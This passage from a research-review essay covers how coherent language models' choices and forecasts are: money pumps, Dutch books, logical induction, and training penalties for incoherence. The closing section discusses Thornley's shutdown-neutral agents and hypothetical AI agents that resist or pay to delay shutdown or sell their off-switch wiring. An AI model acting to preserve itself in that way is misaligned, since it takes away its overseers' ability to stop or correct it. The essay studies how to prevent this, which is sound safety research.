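When the options are presented in one order, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other order, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Averaging over the two orders gives the ranking A, B, C, which doesn't fit the full set of choices the model made in either order.

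The opposite mistake is to ask each question once and treat every cycle as a settled preference. Comparing three options in pairs gives eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. A model that has no preference among the options and answers at random will therefore seem to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to avoid this by estimating both what a model values and how reliably it acts on those values. Their method allows for random lapses, a habit of repeating the last action, and a failure to plan ahead.

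Random choices can still lose a model money. If a model accepts 40 per cent of offers to pay a cent to swap one gamble for an equally good one, a trader who keeps offering swaps back and forth will make an average of 40 cents per hundred offers. The trader can't be sure that the model will accept any one offer, but the model is almost certain to lose money over a long enough series.

Fitting a utility function can hide cycles, much as averaging can. The usual method gives each option a number and assumes that the bigger the gap between two numbers, the more often the model chooses the higher one. The fitted numbers always form a ranking, even if the choices don't. If a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 60 per cent of the time, the best fit gives all three the same number and predicts 50 per cent everywhere, so a weak cycle looks like slightly noisy indifference. In 2025,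 Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to many pairwise choices. According to Andrews, they found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, though some of the goals that emerged were unappealing. Such a fit is informative if it also predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to make it, but it can't rule out small cycles or a dependence on the order of the options.

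The studies that report near-coherence and those that report widespread violations disagree less than they seem to, because they test models under different conditions. Studies find more coherence when they use simple numerical options, pool answers or correct for the order of the options. They find more violations when the options are varied or moral, especially if they count each order separately. A trader could choose the wording, order and timing of an offer, so the conditions that produce more violations are the relevant ones for judging whether a model can be exploited.

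Consistency in one kind of task also may not carry over to another. Abels and his colleagues estimated models' preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks, and from three games in which players must balance their own payoff against other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The preferences estimated from the questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Estimates from one game did help predict behaviour in the others, so the models weren't simply erratic. A model that looks generous in a simple allocation task may cooperate less in a game because it predicts that its partner will cheat, or because it doesn't plan far enough ahead.

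### From inconsistent choices to lost money

None of the choice tests so far carried out a series of trades. Song and his colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, asked each question in isolation, so a cycle in their results means that a model's separate answers conflict. To lose money that a person has entrusted to it, the model must also hold something to trade, accept the offers one after another, and fail to detect that it has returned to where it began.

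In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed, according to Andrews' summary, that language models are directly exploitable through Dutch books when their probabilities are incoherent and through money pumps when their preferences are intransitive. They also sought to repair the weakness by applying standards of rationality to the models' answers. Repairing intransitive preferences requires reversing at least one choice in every cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 95 per cent of the time, but C over A only 55 per cent of the time. Reversing the choice of C over A breaks the cycle by changing the model's least consistent choice.

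Even an exploitable model may not lose much. The models that Song and his colleagues tested had few cycles, and the money pump index is tiny for a shopper whose choices are almost perfectly consistent. The gap between buying and selling prices looks like a more practical danger. Exploiting it takes two trades and no search for a cycle, and the gap appeared in the models that did best on the axioms.

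### Sure gains and dominated combinations

Song, Wasson, Tak, and Buchanan and Foster presented each choice to the model separately and never added the results together, so their studies give little evidence about whether models forgo sure gains or choose dominated combinations.

Buchanan and Foster report that models reject dominated portfolios, by which they mean portfolios with a lower expected return and a higher risk. Such a portfolio can still do better in some states of the world, so picking it isn't a dominated choice, and someone who enjoyed risk might reasonably pick it.

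One of Tak's examples comes closer to a forgone sure gain. Asked whether it preferred to receive $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B settled on "Indifferent" in its written reasoning, on the grounds that an AI can't receive money, but then answered $30. When the prompt told it to act angry, it reasoned that anger would make it stop caring and answered "Indifferent". This single transcript doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model may pass up free money because it is playing a role or doubts that the money is real, even if it compares amounts correctly.

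Combinations of decisions are a more serious concern. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that taking decisions one at a time can lead to dominated combinations, and their proof also covers the formula that fits Buchanan and Foster's models. If β is 0.005, a typical value in Buchanan and Foster's results, and the formula is applied to dollars, then a gain of x dollars is worth x − 0.005x². An agent that values money this way faces two decisions.

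| Decision | Option | Average value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | $50 for certain | 37.5 | chosen |
| Gains | Coin toss: gain $33 or $73 | 37.0 | |
| Losses | Lose $50 for certain | −62.5 | |
| Losses | Coin toss: lose $68 or $28 | −61.5 | chosen |

The agent's choices together leave it with a coin toss between losing $18 and gaining $22. The two options it turned down would have given it a coin toss between losing $17 and gaining $23. If the same coin settles both gambles, the agent is a dollar worse off whichever way the coin lands. Its preferences are transitive, and it did not choose the worse option in either decision.

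Whether a model would do this depends on whether it considers the decisions together. A test could present both decisions in one prompt, as Tversky and Kahneman presented them together to people, and then present them one at a time to an agent that uses software tools and keeps a running account. The second version is closer to how such agents work, because a purchase in the morning and a sale in the afternoon may come from separate calls to the same model, neither of which includes a record of the other.

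## Can an AI system be trained or designed to be coherent?

If all of a model's sessions shared one record of its prices and choices, the model could check each new answer against the earlier ones. But the computation needed for this can grow very quickly as the record gets longer.

### What a computer can check

The linear program for finding Dutch books needs a list of atoms, and 300 yes-or-no claims could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

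A better method might avoid listing every combination of true and false, but probably not in every case. Suppose an agent charges a full dollar for a ticket on one complicated claim, built from simple claims with "and", "or" and "not". This price is coherent exactly when some combination of true and false for the simple claims makes the complicated one true. Finding out whether such a combination exists is the *satisfiability problem*. It is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody has found a method that finds one quickly in every case. Checking the coherence of an arbitrary list of prices is also NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*.

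Claims about mathematics are even harder. A computer can list theorems forever, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of ordinary logic, whether it is a logical truth. Yet perfect coherence requires an agent to price every logical truth at a dollar. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the agent has to be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

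### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard that a computer can meet. It ignores bettors who need too much computation to find their bets, and it forbids only losses that grow without limit. The setup has five parts:

1. Each day, a reasoner posts a price for every sentence of a formal language. A ticket on a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true.
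2. A slow theorem-prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. A *trader* submits an order each day, stating how many tickets it will buy or sell at any given prices. It must work out the order in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. We value the trader's cash and tickets in every *plausible world*, which is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems published so far.
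5. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits. For example, a reasoner that always charges 50 cents for a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2", even after a proof appears on day 10, is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying a ticket every day.

| Day | Tickets held | Total paid | Lowest plausible value of the tickets | Lowest plausible profit |
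|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $10 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $100 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, but its profit grows forever, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose neither of two sentences has a proof, but there is a proof that at least one is true. A trader spends $5 on ten tickets for the first sentence at 20 cents each and ten for the second at 30 cents each. Once the theorem-prover outputs that proof, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

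Logical induction is a weaker standard than avoiding every Dutch book. A reasoner might price a sentence and its negation at 51 cents each on Monday and correct the mistake on Tuesday. It would be certain to lose two cents on Monday, but it could still be a logical inductor, because no trader can repeat that profit indefinitely.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one.

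1. List every efficient trader. The algorithm does this by pairing each possible program with each possible polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that overruns.
2. Give each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and treat each budget as a separate copy of the trader. Scale down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. Combine all the copies into one trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets, which is $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would make unlimited profits for the firm, while the other copies could lose at most $2 in total.
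4. On day n, search for prices at which the firm's order can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all days, the firm then gains less than a dollar. It therefore doesn't exploit the prices, so no efficient trader does.

We can see why suitable prices exist by raising the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell. Eventually the firm stops trading, or the price reaches a dollar or zero. Nobody can gain by buying a one-dollar ticket for a dollar or by selling one for nothing.

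This works only if orders change gradually as prices change. Suppose a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above trades at every price. If the trader's order has to change continuously, it must pass through a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. A fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to all the sentences in the order at once.

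### Guarantees without deadlines

The price of each sentence approaches a fixed value, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices are fully coherent: every theorem costs a dollar, every sentence the theorems refute costs nothing, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of the sentence "one or the other is true" is the sum of their prices.

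Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. A reasoner could meet it while pricing both "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" at a dollar until the day it ran the program. Logical inductors also learn from patterns. If a program can efficiently write out an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar, even if the theorem isn't proved until much later. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches ten cents.

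There is also no general method for calculating how long a logical inductor will take to learn a pattern, and its prices on any given day may be badly incoherent. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't select which questions are worth working on. Garrabrant and his colleagues present it as a theoretical model. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, adds that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. A tighter time limit would give an inductor that runs faster but learns fewer patterns.

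### Penalties that need no correct answers

A more practical approach is to measure a model's incoherence on a manageable set of questions and train the model to reduce it. Andrews proposes generating artificial bets or purchases and calculating a penalty from the model's answers. The penalty could be the arbitrage profit available from betting against the model's stated probabilities, or 1 minus the CCEI for its purchases. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which events will happen or what the model ought to want.

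The theorems behind these penalties show that answers pass "if and only if" some probability distribution or utility function fits them. If the penalty is zero, no other test of the same answers could reveal a conflict with that standard. Most benchmarks check only selected rules, so a model could pass them and still be incoherent. Andrews also recommends asking the same question in different words and penalising differences between the answers. He would keep the model in one role for each set of questions, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree when it plays two different people.

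His third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using a theorem that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. Recall the model that bought seven rain tickets at 60 cents and two dry tickets at 40 cents, then 20 rain tickets and 70 dry ones after the prices had switched. The test works as follows:

1. Suppose the buyer is a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with a single probability for rain. On each occasion, it buys tickets until, for every state, the state's probability times the utility of an extra dollar there equals the ticket price times some number λ. This number is the same for both tickets on one occasion but can change between occasions.
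2. Pair larger payouts with smaller ones so that each state, and each occasion, appears equally often among the larger and the smaller payouts. Here we pair the seven rain tickets with the two dry ones, and the 70 dry tickets with the 20 rain ones.
3. In each pair, divide the price of the ticket with the larger payout by the price of the other, and multiply the results. The probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the λs cancel because the occasions balance. Each pair then contributes only the utility of an extra dollar at the larger payout divided by its utility at the smaller one, which can't be more than 1 for a risk-averse buyer.
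4. The product therefore can't be more than 1. Here it is 0.60/0.40 × 0.60/0.40, or 2.25, so no single probability and risk-averse utility function fit both purchases.

Echenique and Saito also proved the harder converse, that purchases that pass every such test fit some probability distribution and some risk-averse utility function. To turn these tests into a penalty, Andrews counts a pair only if the larger payout, multiplied by a fraction e, is still larger than the smaller one. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e at which the purchases pass. In both pairs above, the smaller payout is 2/7 of the larger, so the penalty is 5/7.

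Andrews found no study that had run this joint test on a language model. The test may also be too strict. It would penalise a model that preferred known odds to unknown ones, as many people do in Ellsberg's problem, and some developers might want that caution.

### Does training make models more coherent?

Several studies suggest that an AI system can be trained to be coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's forecasts, and that its arbitrage violations fell on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training didn't target them. This makes sense because the true probabilities are coherent, so forecasts close enough to them must be nearly coherent too.

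Other researchers targeted consistency or updating directly. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models violated a condition like the one Reason and colleagues tested, that a current probability should equal the average of the probabilities the model expects to give later. They reduced the violations by fine-tuning on a measure of the model's own inconsistency. Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to imitate the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' rule, the formula for conditionalization. The models improved greatly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. This is a different kind of evidence from Kim and colleagues' result, because the Bayesian program gives a model correct answers to copy, while a penalty for self-inconsistency only indicates that some of the model's answers conflict.

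Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the Dutch book linear program as a training reward for whole sets of forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when it was given all 14 stock questions together, and such a reward might teach a model like it to consider the related questions even when it is given only one. Andrews and Sarkar haven't tried this, but a small experiment by Dragonevskiy used a similar penalty.

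### Training against a bettor with a few tickets

Dragonevskiy makes the checking manageable by limiting the bettor to small sets of logically related tickets. With two tickets, the bettor can compare a claim with its negation, or compare two wordings of the same claim. With three, it can also compare two claims with their conjunction. For any fixed number of tickets, a computer can check all the sets in polynomial time.

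Limiting the number of tickets a bettor can use leaves some incoherence undetected. Suppose a model is certain that exactly one of Ada and Ben will come to a party, exactly one of Ben and Carla, and exactly one of Ada and Carla. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. A bettor limited to two tickets can't find a sure loss, but a bettor with three can sell the model one on each claim for $3 in total and never pay out more than $2.

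Dragonevskiy says that a model "understands" a set of words to the extent that such a bettor can't profit from its answers about them. The word "understands" is misleading, since he accepts that a coherent believer in a flat earth would pass this test.

Dragonevskiy also argues that predicting text creates incoherence, but for a different reason from Goldstein's. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first wrote 70 per cent of the formal text, and the second wrote 70 per cent of the informal text. A perfect text predictor would give the claim a 70 per cent chance after a formal question and 30 per cent after an informal one. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 30 cents in one session and sell it for 70 cents in the other. The predictor is right about the text, because style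 is evidence of who wrote it, but a user's choice of style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, so he adds a penalty that compares answers to different wordings.

In his first training experiment, he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on yes-or-no facts and penalised it by the profit of the best two-ticket bettor. The typical arbitrage profit from a claim and its negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model he trained on the facts alone. But average accuracy on new facts was 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the other model, and two of the four training runs did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. The penalty had pushed some probabilities to 50 per cent and others to extremes that were consistent with one another but wrong.

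He then added a third term, a squared-error penalty on claims whose truth he knew, and ran the training ten times.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Trained on facts alone | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Arbitrage profit, same claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
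| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The two formats were different languages, with one question in Russian and the other in English. The squared-error penalty alone left the profit between formats at 0.137, so the agreement across formats came from the bettor's penalty. For negations, the squared-error penalty alone cut the profit to 0.118, and the bettor's penalty accounted for the rest of the reduction.

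The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, halving the profit between formats and slightly raising accuracy. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on new facts fell to 51 per cent in one of four runs, but four later runs with other settings avoided this. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the perfect bettor with a small neural network and gave it four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit and four that couldn't, without saying which were which. It learned to put 75 per cent of its stakes on the profitable sets, up from about half.

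These results need independent confirmation. Dragonevskiy is the paper's only author, no outside expert has reviewed it, and he recorded his predictions before each experiment in his own files. The test questions also followed templates much like those in training. When he reworded the negation for Phi-3.5-mini, the profit rose from almost nothing to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for the model without the penalties. He hasn't tested whether the coherence carries over to ordinary conversation.

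Instead of training a model to be coherent, one can correct its answers afterwards by moving them to the nearest coherent probabilities. Dragonevskiy tried this on the original Qwen2.5-1.5B. It raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent on claims and their negations but lowered it from 50 to 47 per cent on pairs of wordings. The drop is consistent with the proof that such corrections can reduce squared error in every state, because accuracy only counts whether a probability is on the right side of 50 per cent. If a model gives a true claim 55 per cent in one wording and 35 per cent in the other, averaging them to 45 reduces the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but leaves neither answer correct.

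### Coherence without content

The failed runs show that a model can satisfy a coherence penalty without learning anything useful. An answer of 50 per cent to every question passes any test that compares a claim only with its negation or a rewording. Larger sets of questions would expose the problem. For example, a model that gives 50 per cent to "Ada wins", "Ben wins" and "Ada or Ben wins" loses 50 cents to a bettor who sells it tickets on the first two claims and buys a ticket on the third from it.

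A forecaster who is certain of one arbitrary outcome will pass any test for sure losses, whatever the questions. In the stock test, a model could always treat it as certain that the return will fall between 0 and 1. It would give a probability of 1 to every event that includes this range and 0 to every other event, so the arbitrage profit would be exactly zero. Whenever it was wrong about the range, 8 of its 14 answers would be completely wrong. It would need to be right nearly two thirds of the time to match the Brier scores of the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested.

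Something similar happened in Dragonevskiy's measurements before any training. Qwen2.5-7B looked almost perfectly coherent on average, but it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly everything. Larger models seemed more coherent at least partly because they were more confident.

A model can also pass the joint test with purchases that give no information about the probability it assigns to rain. If it always buys equal numbers of rain and dry tickets, it passes at any prices. Its payout on each occasion is then the same whether it rains or stays dry, so the larger payout in each pair has to come from an occasion when it bought more tickets of both kinds, and the occasions can never balance.

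Developers can rule out empty beliefs by also scoring forecasts against what happens. Goals are harder to check, because no outcome shows which goals are correct. If an agent satisfies the four axioms, an agent with all the opposite preferences does too, with −u in place of u. An administrator who wants to save as many patients as possible and one who wants to kill as many as possible can be equally coherent. Andrews therefore offers his penalties as a supplement to other training, not a replacement. If Grace is right that coherent agents waste less, training a system with bad goals to be coherent could make it more dangerous.

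### Agents with gaps on purpose

Thornley wants to give AI systems a particular kind of incomplete preference, so that they won't resist being shut down. His agent prefers one course of events to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. If it collects coins, it prefers five coins before an early shutdown to three before an early shutdown. But it has no preference between three coins before an early shutdown and any number before a late one.

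Exact indifference wouldn't work, because an agent that was indifferent between three coins with an early shutdown and three with a late one would prefer four with a late shutdown to three with an early one, and might pay to delay its shutdown. If the agent has a preferential gap instead, the extra coin doesn't create a preference. If resisting shutdown costs a coin however long the agent runs, resisting leaves it with fewer coins for any given length of run, so it has a reason not to resist.

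Thornley and his co-authors proposed a way to train this in 2024. The agent plays a series of rounds in a small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward for each round is the number of coins it collected divided by the most it could have collected in a round of that length. The trainers reduce this reward each time the agent repeats a length from earlier in the series.

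In a simplified version, suppose each repetition of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the agent collects every available coin in ten rounds. If it always chooses the long round, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on, or about 6.5 in total. If it chooses long or short at random with equal probability, it earns about 8.0 on average. Choosing at random is its best option because it can't tell which round of the series it is in. Adding coins to the long round doesn't change this, because the reward depends on the share of the available coins collected, not their number. The agents that Thornley and his co-authors trained in this way learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between lengths nearly at random. Agents with an ordinary reward for coins learned to favour the length that offered more.

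A system's random choices in a small grid are weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do. The more capable system might learn to vary the length only in situations that resemble its training. Developers also usually reward systems for finishing long tasks, which could teach the systems to prefer staying on.

Having no preference about shutdown also doesn't give an agent a reason to keep the off switch working. If it could sell the switch's wiring for a coin, it would have one more coin however long it ran before shutdown, so it would prefer to sell. Developers would have to give it some other reason to protect the switch.

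Some critics expect the gaps to close as the agent plans ahead, as Wentworth and Lorell argued for committees. Petersen's proof that some gaps survive is somewhat reassuring. It requires that results can be sorted into separate groups, with the results in each group comparable to one another. We couldn't sort the egg and the album this way, but Thornley's agent is designed to meet the condition, with one group for each length. However, the proof covers only definite results, not gambles, and a real system will rarely know exactly when it will be shut down.

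Training for these gaps can also conflict with training for coherence. A test that requires the same definite answer every time, such as Tak and colleagues' test of completeness, would count the agent's random choices as failures, and a penalty based on that test would train it to settle on one length. A penalty for money lost over a series of trades could leave the gaps in place if the agent avoids the losses in some other way. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent the losses, but the agent has to remember its earlier choices. An agent that chooses afresh each time could swap three coins and an early shutdown for three coins and a late shutdown, then swap that for two coins and an early shutdown, losing a coin.
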